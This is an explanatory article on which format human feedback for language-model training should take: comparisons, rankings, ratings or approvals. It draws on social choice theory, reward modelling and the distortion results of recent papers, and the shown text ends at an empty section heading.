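# What format human feedback to AI should take: comparisons, rankings, ratings or written input

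## The formats, and why the choice affects what can be aggregated

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first train a model to predict text and then train it further on human feedback about what it writes. This feedback can take several formats. The people who give it, called evaluators, can compare two of the model's responses to a prompt, rank several, rate each on a scale, give one a thumbs up or down, or write out what they think. Some developers ask people for general principles instead of judgments of particular responses.

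Evaluators disagree, so developers have to combine their feedback into one direction for training. Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences or judgments into one decision, have worked on this problem since the 1950s, mostly with elections in mind. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argued that AI developers should draw on this work. In one section, they list the forms that feedback can take and ask "which of these are most natural and useful?" The question is still open. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised in September 2026, asks whether choices between pairs of responses, the usual format, capture people's preferences as intended.

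### Three tests for a format

Conitzer and colleagues want feedback to be natural for people to give, informative about their preferences and values, and usable by developers to align a system. A comment in an open text box may be natural and informative, but they thought developers could not train on it with the methods of 2024. Sorting responses alphabetically is easy, and a training program could read the result, but developers would learn nothing from the order about what the person values. Ranking neural networks by inspecting their weights, the huge tables of numbers inside them, would give developers usable data, but no human could produce such a ranking naturally or meaningfully.

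How well a feedback format works depends on the task. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, a 2026 paper on combining thumbs up or down with pairwise choices, notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, while comparisons can be far better at ordering the strongest candidates once someone has found them.

Conitzer and colleagues also suggest letting evaluators choose their own format. Elections seldom allow this, though some let voters rank only a few candidates or vote for a whole party at once. An evaluator of an AI system might judge single responses, whole conversations, long-term interactions with one user, or published principles. They might give an approval, a comparison, a full or partial ranking, an imprecise rating such as "between 7 and 9", or free text that a language model would translate into something more formal. This choice would make giving feedback more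 natural but aggregating it harder. A developer would have to make one person's ranking comparable with another's thumbs up, and people who picked a richer format might have more influence.

### From feedback to a trained model

Whether a format is usable depends on what developers do with it. Their main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert divides into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's instructions. Second, they collect evaluators' feedback on its responses and use it to train a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, which can score any response. Third, they score new responses from the language model and adjust it to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. RLHF is now one of several training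 stages, alongside training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and AI models supply part of the feedback. Leading labs still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Fitting a reward model takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. If responses *i* and *j* have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the chance that an evaluator prefers *i* is

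$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two has an 88% chance. Adding five to every score changes no probability, because only the differences between scores matter. Developers choose the scores that make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible.

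The formula gives each response a single score for everyone, so it treats disagreement as noise around a common opinion, even though there often isn't one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people's preferences differ, fitting the formula to their comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many rivals it beats, summed over all voters. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

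When the model fits the comparisons as well as it can, the average chance it gives a response of beating a random rival equals the share of such contests the response really wins. Otherwise, raising or lowering the response's score would improve the fit. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equality back to the mathematician Zermelo. Because the average chance rises with the score, ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by share of contests won, which is the Borda order. Real reward models learn from sparse data and cannot score each response independently, so they match Borda only approximately, but a developer who fits this model to comparisons is still using something close to a voting rule, whether or not they know it.

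### How much each format can carry

Comparisons and rankings are ordinal feedback because they record which response is better but not by how much. Ratings are cardinal feedback, which records how good a response is or how much better it is than another. A graded comparison adds some cardinal information by having the evaluator also mark whether the preference is strong.

One way to size up the formats is to count bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With four responses to judge, the ceilings are these:

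| Format | Possible answers | Most bits | What goes unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 2 | 1 | The other two responses; the size of the preference |
| Approval or disapproval of each | 16 | 4 | The order among approved responses, and among rejected ones |
| Full ranking | 24 | about 4.6 | The gaps between places; whether any response is good |
| Seven-point rating of each | 2,401 | about 11.2 | The order of responses with equal ratings |

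A written comment has no fixed limit on how much information it can carry. The figure for rankings also indicates how many comparisons are needed to build one, which *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) puts on the order of log(*m*!) for *m* options. For four responses, the worst case is five comparisons.

A format that can carry more bits may not provide more usable information. An evaluator conveys the maximum only if every possible answer was equally likely beforehand. Someone who gives only fives and sixes on the seven-point scale conveys at most four bits about four responses, no more than with a thumbs up or down on each. Some of that information may reflect only carelessness or a personal habit of using the scale.

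*Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) reports that several major open RLHF projects collected graded comparisons (on an eight-point scale in an early Anthropic study) and then reduced them to two or three values before fitting the reward model. To measure the value of finer scales, Kagrecha and colleagues asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, on an eleven-point scale. They used answers from about half the group to predict the spread of answers in the other half. When the answers were reduced to two points, a trained neural network did hardly better than an adjusted average. With five points, it matched the average using about 44% fewer people, and with eleven points, about 54% fewer. Finer scales helped most when the aggregation method used the extra detail. The gap arises because, for each cut-off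 on the scale, averaging uses only which side of it a person's answer falls on. That limitation probably applies to RLHF too, though the percentages may not, since the questions were survey items rather than chatbot responses.

### Twenty-three evaluators and three responses

A small election in Conitzer and colleagues shows how much hangs on format. Suppose 23 evaluators have these rankings of responses A, B and C:

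| Evaluators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Nobody changes their mind in what follows. Only the developer's question and the rule for combining the answers vary.

If the developer asks only for first choices, the only way to aggregate them is to count them, and B wins with nine, against eight for A and six for C.

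If the developer collects enough comparisons to know the total for every pair, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so no response beats both of the others. Borda count adds up each response's wins, which gives A 20 (12 + 8), B 24 (11 + 13), and C 25 (10 + 15). C therefore wins, and an ideal Bradley–Terry reward model would also score C highest, even though 13 of the 23 people prefer B to C.

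Ranked Pairs, another voting rule, takes the majorities from largest to smallest and keeps each one unless it would form a circle with those already kept. It keeps C over A and B over C, drops A over B, and elects B. Both rules belong to a class, described by Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016), that needs only the pairwise totals and not the individual rankings. That suits AI training, where a developer can estimate the totals by asking many people about one pair each. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers keep only the majority verdict on each pair before fitting the reward model. The ideal reward model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Here each response wins one, so all three tie.

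Instant runoff repeatedly removes the response with the fewest first choices and passes its supporters to their next choice. Here it removes C, four of C's supporters move to A and two to B, and A wins by 12 to 11. The result depends on more than the pairwise totals. Suppose that in a different group four people have the order ABC, four BAC, five BCA, eight CAB and two CBA. Every pairwise total is the same as before, but A now has the fewest first choices and is removed, and B beats C by 13 to 10. A developer with only one comparison per person could not tell the two groups apart, however many people answered.

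Instant runoff requires less information from each evaluator if the developer can return to the same people, asking everyone for a first choice and then, after each elimination, asking only the eliminated option's supporters for their next choice. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (de Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026) proves that with *m* options, the number of bits each evaluator must send grows as (log *m*)² in the worst case. Borda and Ranked Pairs can require everyone's full ranking, about *m* log *m* bits each, if the outcome has to be exact. So the format that requires the least information for a given rule depends partly on whether evaluators answer once or several times.

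Full rankings can therefore be used with any of these rules, but each of the three responses wins under at least one of them. No mathematical result establishes which rule is right. Arrow's theorem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem*, is that no procedure for combining rankings meets all of a short list of plausible conditions except in the very simplest cases, so every rule has some defect that critics can cite.

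Approvals show where each person draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable, which the rankings don't. If all 23 people approve their top two, C wins with 19 approvals, ahead of B with 15 and A with 12. If they approve only their favorite, B wins, as it does when only first choices are counted.

Ratings can also show how strongly people prefer one option to another. If everyone gives 10 to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third, the totals are 84 for A, 96 for B and 73 for C, so B wins. If second choices get 9 instead, because people like them nearly as much as their first, the totals become 116, 144 and 177, and C wins. If the eight people who put A first rate the options 10, 1 and 0, while the rest, who hardly care, rate them 2, 1 and 0, A wins with 84 points to 24 for B and 25 for C. The rankings are identical in all three cases, so no rule that uses only rankings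 could respond to the difference.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions by asking its customers which responses they find more helpful. Most customers come from well-off families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but the students who needed the grant to afford college lose a great deal. Comparisons record which response each person prefers, but not how much the choice matters to them. Social choice theorists measure the worst-case loss from this missing information as distortion. Ratings could record how much the choice matters, provided that people used the scale in comparable ways.

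## The case for comparisons and rankings

Someone who compares two responses only has to decide which is better, without working out what a 7 out of 10 means and applying that standard consistently to a few hundred responses. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) say comparison data is attractive because people often find it far easier to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score.

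Evaluators also don't need to share a scale when they make comparisons. If one person never rates anything above 6 and another never rates anything below 8, averaging their ratings mixes their opinions with their rating habits. They can still both say that A is better than B and mean the same thing.

Existing training methods can use comparisons directly. RLHF fits a reward model to them, while a popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the language model to favor the responses people chose. Both normally assume the Bradley–Terry formula, which real choices may not follow. Pukdee and colleagues proved that, even when they don't, fitting the formula finds the scores whose predicted choices come closest to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

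### Splitting rankings into pairs

Rankings keep most of these advantages and yield more comparisons per session. A ranking of four responses implies six pairwise comparisons, and the evaluator reads only those four, whereas six separate pairs would require reading twelve. According to Halpern and colleagues, RLHF developers often convert rankings into pairs before fitting the reward model.

The six pairs contain less evidence than six people's separate comparisons would, because once someone has put A over B, B over C and C over D, the other three pairs follow. If the pairs are pooled without recording who produced them, the developer also can't tell which preferences came from the same person. The two groups of 23 evaluators described earlier differed only in how individuals combined their preferences, but instant runoff elected A in one group and B in the other.

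It is useful to record which answers came from the same person. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved that a broad class of estimators, including most practical learning methods, can't use anonymous comparisons to recover how much the strength of a preference varies from person to person. This becomes possible when the data match each comparison with another by the same person. They used the estimate to correct DPO and tested the result on a simulated population of three equal groups with different tastes. Ordinary DPO favored the middle group's ideal response, while the corrected version favored the ideals of the two outer groups, where average welfare was highest. A developer who splits rankings into pairs could keep this benefit by storing an evaluator code with each pair.

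### What happens to strength of preference

The main objection to comparisons is that they hide how much people care. Suppose nine in ten people prefer response *y* to response *y′* by 0.2 points, and one in ten prefer *y′* by 2.94. Under Bradley–Terry, people in the majority choose *y* 55% of the time and people in the minority choose it 5% of the time. The overall share choosing *y* is

$$0.9 \times 0.55 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.50$$

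The choices split evenly, but *y′* gives higher average welfare, by 0.1 × 2.94 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.114 points.

This happens because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. A preference of 0.2 raises the chance that someone chooses their preferred response five percentage points above even. A preference of 2.94 is almost fifteen times as strong but raises it only 45 points, nine times as much, so nine mild preferences cancel one strong one. Collecting more comparisons of this pair won't help, because the choices would still split 50–50 if *y* and *y′* traded places in the example, even though *y* would then be the better response. Halpern and colleagues note that the same problem arises whenever the relationship between strength of preference and chance of choosing is not a straight line.

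Comparisons can favor bland compromises when people's tastes differ. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third have the opposite tastes, and the rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium wins about 50.3% of its comparisons with either, so DPO trains the model to favor medium summaries.

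### How large the loss can get

Defenders of comparisons can answer that an imperfect choice may still be a good one. Distortion measures how bad the choice can be. It is the highest ratio, across all possible populations, of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare from the method's choice. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average welfare, and a distortion of 2 means people might get only half of it.

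Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out the distortion of the main training methods. They put the value that a person places on each response between 0 and 1, and multiply the difference between two values by β before applying the Bradley–Terry formula, so β stands for how sharply choices follow preferences. Someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1, and more than 99% of the time if β is 5. Gölz and colleagues proved that when each person gives one comparison and there are many responses to choose from, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

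$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

even with unlimited people. This comes to about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. Sharper choices make the guarantee worse, because people then pick their favorite almost every time whether they care a little or a lot.

The proof uses a larger version of the 50–50 example. A small minority values one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and all the others at a tiny amount. With the right group sizes, every pair splits evenly, so a rule can only guess which response is special. If people give several comparisons each, a rule might identify the special response by looking at each person's answers together. Even then, the limit applies to any rule that rarely picks a response that loses to every other, which includes both methods compared below.

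Nash learning from human feedback uses comparisons without turning them into a single score per response. The developer trains a model to predict which of any two responses people would prefer, then sets up a game in which two versions of the language model answer the same prompt. Each version's payoff is the chance that people prefer its response. The developer looks for a version that no opponent beats more than half the time, usually by having the model play against opponents generated from versions of itself produced during training.

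If one response beats every other by majority, the solution to this game always gives that response. If the majorities form a cycle, it chooses among the responses at random, with fixed probabilities. For the 23 evaluators, it would give B with probability 7/11, A with probability 3/11 and C with probability 1/11. An ideal RLHF model, with no limit on how far training could move it, would always give C.

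The guarantee holds because no opponent beats the game's solution more than half the time, so the solution at least ties with the policy, or way of choosing responses, that has the highest average welfare. A tie limits how far the solution's average welfare can fall below that policy's. RLHF's scores follow the Borda order, which reflects how a response does against an average rival rather than the best one, so the error enters the proof twice. Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF's distortion is at least about β, or twice the minimum possible, when β is large, and at most the square of that minimum.

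Those figures leave out the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point. With the penalty, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. In one construction, most people like response *c* best, like *a* slightly and don't like *b* at all, while a tiny minority loves *b*. Nearly all the comparisons involve *c*, which the starting model almost never writes. The minority's support lets *b* beat *c* slightly more often than *a* does, so *b* gets a higher score than *a*. The penalty prevents the model from moving to *c*, so training pushes it toward *b*, although *a* has far higher average welfare.

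In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) traced the exponential loss in this construction to the mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the starting model writes. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The later paper analyzes RLHF with a cap on extreme scores and finds that, in a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β times *B*, where *B* is an upper limit on the logarithm of the mismatch. When the two sets of responses have the same distribution, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. The paper's plain-language summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

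This removes most of the case against RLHF as a way of using comparisons, if developers collect the comparisons on responses typical of the model they are about to train. The 50–50 problem remains because it limits every method. The choice of pairs can also matter for ordinary opinions. Shirali and colleagues estimated people's preferences from 1,519 Pew survey questions and varied how often each answer appeared as the alternative in a comparison. With preferences unchanged, this could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

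### What one or two comparisons per person reveal

Developers can also learn more from comparisons by choosing which questions to ask. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proved that one comparison per person can be enough to find the response with the highest average welfare. The paper's model describes each response by a list of *d* numbers, φ, which in practice would come from a language model's internal representation of the text. Each person has a matching list of weights, θ, and values a response at θ · φ, the weighted sum. In the main version of the model, people always choose the response they value more.

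The developer shows each person a pair of responses that differ in a random direction *q*, and records a 1 if the person prefers the response on the *q* side and a 0 otherwise. For any one person, the average of this answer times *q* points in the direction of θ, with the same scaling constant $c_d$ for everyone. Averaging over the population therefore gives the average person's weights:

$$\bar{\theta} = \frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{answer} \times q]$$

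The average welfare of any response is then $\bar{\theta}$ · φ. The number of people needed grows in proportion to *d*.

This is consistent with the 50–50 example because Ge and colleagues make two assumptions that the example breaks. First, they give every person's θ the same length, so nobody cares more than anybody else overall, and someone who cares little about one pair must care about other pairs. Second, they let the developer create pairs that differ in any direction. Someone who only just prefers *y* will switch sides when the developer alters the pair slightly, while someone with a strong preference won't, so answers to many different pairs show how strong the preferences are. The 50–50 example has only one pair, and its minority may care more overall.

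The argument relies heavily on the assumption that everyone's θ has the same length. Doubling someone's θ would double their influence on average welfare without changing any of their answers, so no number of comparisons could detect it. The assumption resembles one person, one vote, which many people would consider fair. But in a case like the Pell Grant, where some students have far more at stake than other users, it ignores that difference, which is part of the problem.

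Even under these assumptions, one comparison per person doesn't show how unequally welfare is spread. Ge and colleagues show this with a population in which half the people have weights θ and the other half have exactly −θ. If the two halves disagree about whether responses should be blunt or tactful, every comparison splits 50–50 and every response has an average welfare of zero. The same is true if they disagree about whether responses should be long or short instead. A blunt response would please half the people and annoy the other half in the first case, but leave everyone indifferent in the second. A developer who wanted to avoid divisive responses couldn't tell from one comparison per person whether to avoid blunt ones or long ones.

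Two comparisons from each person can distinguish the populations, because people in the first who choose the blunter response once will choose it again. Ge and colleagues proved that unlimited data with two comparisons per person would determine the whole distribution of preferences. The number of people needed to estimate the spread of welfare still grows only slightly faster than *d*. Their guarantee for finer details requires many more people. For measuring how lopsided the distribution is, that number grows roughly as *d*² with three comparisons per person and as *d*¹¹ with two, though these are upper limits and smaller samples may be enough.

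One graded comparison per person also identifies the whole distribution, for almost any cut-off between a weak and a strong preference. If people were asked whether they strongly prefer a blunt response to a tactful one, up to half the first population would say yes and nobody in the second would. The developer must control both the direction in which the two responses differ and how far apart they are. Everyone must also mean the same thing by "strongly", which brings back some of the need for a shared scale that comparisons avoid. Ge and colleagues leave open how many people the method would need.

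Other researchers have reached similar results with different methods. Halpern and colleagues report that Cherapanamjeri and co-authors (2025) found that having people pick the best of three responses, instead of two, identifies preferences almost completely under suitable conditions. In a paper on "the necessity of ternary preferences", Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) showed that one two-way comparison per person is not enough to judge inequality when choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

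### What an even split can mean

Developers may want to know why people are divided before deciding what to do about it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that a 50–50 split can come from noise, from lasting disagreement, or from people who have no preference but must pick something. These call for different treatment. A developer might average out noise, personalize responses where people firmly disagree, and ask more questions where they have no preference. Anonymous forced choices look the same in all three cases, but two changes to the question tell them apart:

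| Cause of the 50–50 split | The same person answers again | People may abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Agrees with their first answer half the time | Nobody abstains |
| Lasting disagreement | Always agrees with their first answer | Nobody abstains |
| No preference | Agrees with their first answer half the time | Everyone abstains |

Real splits will usually have a mixture of causes. Saravanan and colleagues proved that asking people the same question again makes it possible to measure how much of the disagreement is lasting. The amount increases with how much more often two people disagree with each other than one person changes their own answer. Letting people abstain measures how many have no preference. In their simulations, ordinary comparisons were hardly better than chance for choosing among the three treatments, and only repeats and abstentions together reliably found the right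 one. They have not tried this on human evaluators, who may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make a random answer look like a firm preference.

In the 50–50 example, asking everyone twice would also show the developer that some of the disagreement is lasting, because people would contradict themselves 45.5% of the time, compared with 50% if the split were pure noise. It wouldn't show which response is better, because the figure would be the same if *y* and *y′* traded places. But if everyone answered three times, 16.8% of people would choose *y′* every time and 15.0% would choose *y* every time, and trading places would reverse those shares.

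Gölz and colleagues note that a developer could recover the strength of a person's preferences from comparisons alone if that person judged each pair enough times. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choosing a response more consistently implies a stronger preference for it. But careful evaluators are also more consistent than careless ones, so a developer using the model would mistake their care for stronger preferences.

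## The case for recording how strongly people prefer

Comparisons can fail to show which model is best even when only one person's opinion counts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved this by looking at trade-offs between prompts. Suppose two models give identical responses except on two prompts, with model 1 better on the first and model 2 better on the second. Two people could agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so that one prefers model 1 and the other prefers model 2. Both would give the same answer to every comparison between responses. A training method that uses only those answers has to pick the same model for both people, so it will be wrong for one of them however much data it has. Asking people to compare whole models would show which one they prefer, but Whitfill and Slocum think an evaluator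 might need weeks to decide.

Suppose one model avoids a dangerous error in a medical answer, an improvement worth 100 to the user, while the other has slightly better wording on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. Ordinary training also involves trade-offs between examples. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples through a DPO run, the average fit improved, but 27% of the examples had a worse fit at the end than at the start.

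People can choose consistently even when their preference is weak, so the Bradley–Terry model, which infers strength of preference from consistency, can misjudge it. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and accurate health information to dangerous misinformation. The choice rates are about the same, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

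### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose an alternative from economics. They ask evaluators for the most they would pay to get the better of two responses instead of the worse one, then score the responses so that the differences between scores match those amounts as closely as possible. They proved that, with enough data, this method finds the model a person likes best if each extra dollar is worth the same to that person. They prefer money to a rating scale because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a response rated 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1.

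They hired five evaluators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, who gave amounts for over 25,000 pairs of responses. The evaluators said informally that this took 6–10% longer per item than a plain comparison. They agreed with each other about 67% of the time on a separate set of pairs used to check consistency.

The most direct test used two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for an evaluator to say which model they preferred overall. DPO favored the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases when it used the amounts, and in 83.3% when it used plain comparisons. The two versions disagreed in only 48 cases. The version using amounts was right in 44 of those and the version using comparisons in 16, because both counted as right when the evaluator liked the models equally. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several set-ups and expanded this one after it looked promising,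 which may make the result look stronger than it is.

They also trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, on their dataset:

| Measure | Plain comparisons | Stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, where responses differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where responses differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
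| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The amounts hardly changed how often the model was right overall, but they made it right more often on the pairs that mattered more to people. In exchange, it got worse at style. The gain on Arena-Hard is large in relative terms, though both versions lost to GPT-4 almost every time.

The payments were hypothetical, so evaluators could name amounts they would never actually pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which people gave broadly similar answers whether payments were real or hypothetical, but that research wasn't about chatbots.

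A bigger limitation is that the amounts don't settle disputes between people. Whitfill and Slocum aim to satisfy only the developer's preference, and they divide each evaluator's amounts by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. Suppose a student who depends on a Pell Grant would pay $50 for one improvement and $10 for another, while a well-off student would pay $5 and $1. After the division, their answers are identical. Ge and colleagues made a similar assumption when they gave everyone's weights the same length. Skipping the division would let strong feelings count for more, but it would also give more influence to people with more money, and in practice the well-off student might be the one who names $50.

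### Losses without disagreement

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, worked out how large the loss from trade-offs between prompts can get. They treat a language model as a collection of strategies from its original training, such as answering directly or backtracking to check for mistakes. Further training changes only which strategy the model uses for which prompts, and the model can't tell prompts apart well enough to use the best strategy for each. Training therefore resembles an election, with prompts as voters and strategies as candidates.

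One of their examples, with numbers filled in, has a model that must use the same strategy for three prompts. The table gives the value of each strategy's response:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

C is not the best strategy for any prompt, but it has the highest total. A has the highest Borda count (4, against 3 for C and 2 for B), so RLHF would choose A.

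Zhao and colleagues proved that a case like this exists for every combination of starting model and training method. In the worst case, the trained model falls short of the best available model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. With a hundred times as many strategies, this bound is ten times larger. The proof holds even with unlimited comparisons from evaluators who never make mistakes or disagree.

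Noisy choices don't necessarily reveal how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose the chance of choosing a response is its value divided by the combined value of the two responses. Then people choose the better response 90% of the time whether the two are worth 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.009 and 0.001, even though the first choice matters a hundred times more. Under this assumption, the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies.

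Backtracking may be a real example of strategy C. It wastes effort on questions that the model would have got right anyway, but it helps on the others. For each of 50 math and reasoning questions, Zhao and colleagues found one correct response with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human evaluator, chose the direct response in a substantial majority of cases. Developers can avoid this bias where a computer can check the answers, but not in tasks such as planning a trip, where people have to judge the result.

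Adding a few numerical judgments would limit the loss. Evaluators might, for example, flag especially poor responses or say how large a particular preference is. Zhao and colleagues use an earlier result in voting theory to show that the loss stays below a fixed limit if the developer adds a number of such judgments that grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. The result assumes that the numbers are accurate, which critics of ratings doubt.

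### Whether people can use a scale consistently

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much trouble rating scales cause. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, rated 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and also compared the same paintings in pairs. Agreement about the order of the paintings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but agreement was still higher with comparisons when the researchers used equal numbers of each.

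Testing for agreement about order suits comparisons, because it ignores what ratings record about how far apart two paintings are. The ratings did help measure that distance. Two standard ways of turning the comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 differed by 0.28 points on average, and by 0.16 when the researchers anchored the scores to paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on.

Ratings did better in a test on chatbot responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a project at the chipmaker Nvidia, had evaluators rate two responses to a prompt on a five-point scale and then say which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They trained reward models on different parts of this data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each have a known better response:

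| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain comparisons | 91.5 |
| Graded comparisons | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then graded comparisons | 93.7 |

An extra adjustment raised the combined score to 94.1. The graded version counted a pair marked "much better" three times as heavily as one marked "slightly better". Another method used the same grades to require a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the preference was stronger. It scored 91.5, no better than ignoring the grades. As in the survey experiment by Kagrecha and colleagues, the value of finer answers depended on how the researchers used them. The comparisons also showed preferences that the ratings missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, evaluators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

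Differences between the ratings correlated closely with the graded comparisons (0.90). It probably helped that evaluators gave both kinds of feedback in one sitting, with both responses in front of them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected the two independently and found that they conflicted for 58% of 500 pairs, including cases where people rated two responses equally but preferred one when comparing them. Some of the conflict must be noise, since one evaluator's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time. But part of it was systematic, because people gave higher ratings to denser responses and paid more attention to accuracy when comparing.

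Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using feedback from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and had each pick the best of several responses to a prompt. When people judged the picks by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people judged them with ratings, the comparison-trained model improved it by 4 points and the rating-trained one by 5. A test in one format seems to favor models trained on that format, so neither result shows which format is closer to what people want. RewardBench uses pairs, which makes the strong results from ratings there more impressive.

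### Thumbs up and thumbs down

A thumbs up or down depends on the evaluator's threshold for approving a response, which the developer can't see. A strict person may reject a response that a lenient person accepts, even if both would rank a set of responses in the same order.

Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, calculated how many people a developer needs to rank items despite these hidden thresholds. In their model, everyone agrees on the order of *n* items and approves those above a personal threshold. A developer can tell two items apart only by finding someone whose threshold falls between them, and such people are rare when the items are close. For a nearly perfect ranking, the number of people needed grows as *n*², while the number of comparisons needed grows as *n* log *n*. For 100 responses, that is roughly 10,000 people against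 660 comparisons, ignoring constant factors. A rough ranking takes far fewer people. With about as many people as items, the average error in an item's rank stays below a fixed limit, however many items there are.

In the same model, differences in how people use a scale can be useful. If everyone had the same threshold, approvals would sort the responses into two groups but wouldn't show the order within each.

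Developers can train on approvals without first turning them into a ranking. Conitzer and colleagues point to Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a method from Ethayarajh and co-authors that learns from verdicts on single responses instead of pairs. KTO suits feedback from chatbot users, who usually see one response at a time. But it doesn't reveal each user's threshold for approval, and a thumbs up from a strict user probably means more than one from a lenient user.

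### Combining ratings and comparisons

Developers can combine formats. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) simulated evaluators with a limit on their total effort. A comparison took eight times as much effort as a rating. The evaluators first rated some of 100 items, then mostly compared the ones that had scored well. At the highest effort limit, the correlation between estimated and true scores was about 0.6 with either format alone and over 0.9 with both. The exact split hardly mattered as long as each format got at least 10% of the effort.

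This measure of accuracy gave much more weight to the best items. Mixing the two formats had no advantage in a simpler simulation where all items counted equally, the formats cost the same and pairs were chosen at random. All the simulated evaluators also used the same rating threshold, so the result doesn't show that mixing works when people use scales differently.

Whether ratings are worth collecting also depends on how much they cost relative to comparisons. In simulations from *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, where ratings were right 75% of the time and comparisons 85%, adding ratings helped little when a comparison cost twice as much as a rating. When the cost rose to three times as much, the loss from choosing the wrong items increased by 57–167% for a method that used only comparisons, but by 43–88% for one that could use both. Using only ratings was never competitive.

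Comparing two new responses means reading both, so for long responses a comparison probably takes about as much work as two ratings. Rating some responses and comparing others may then have little benefit. But an evaluator who has just read two responses to compare them can also rate them with little extra effort, as Nvidia's evaluators did.

### Response time as a sign of strength

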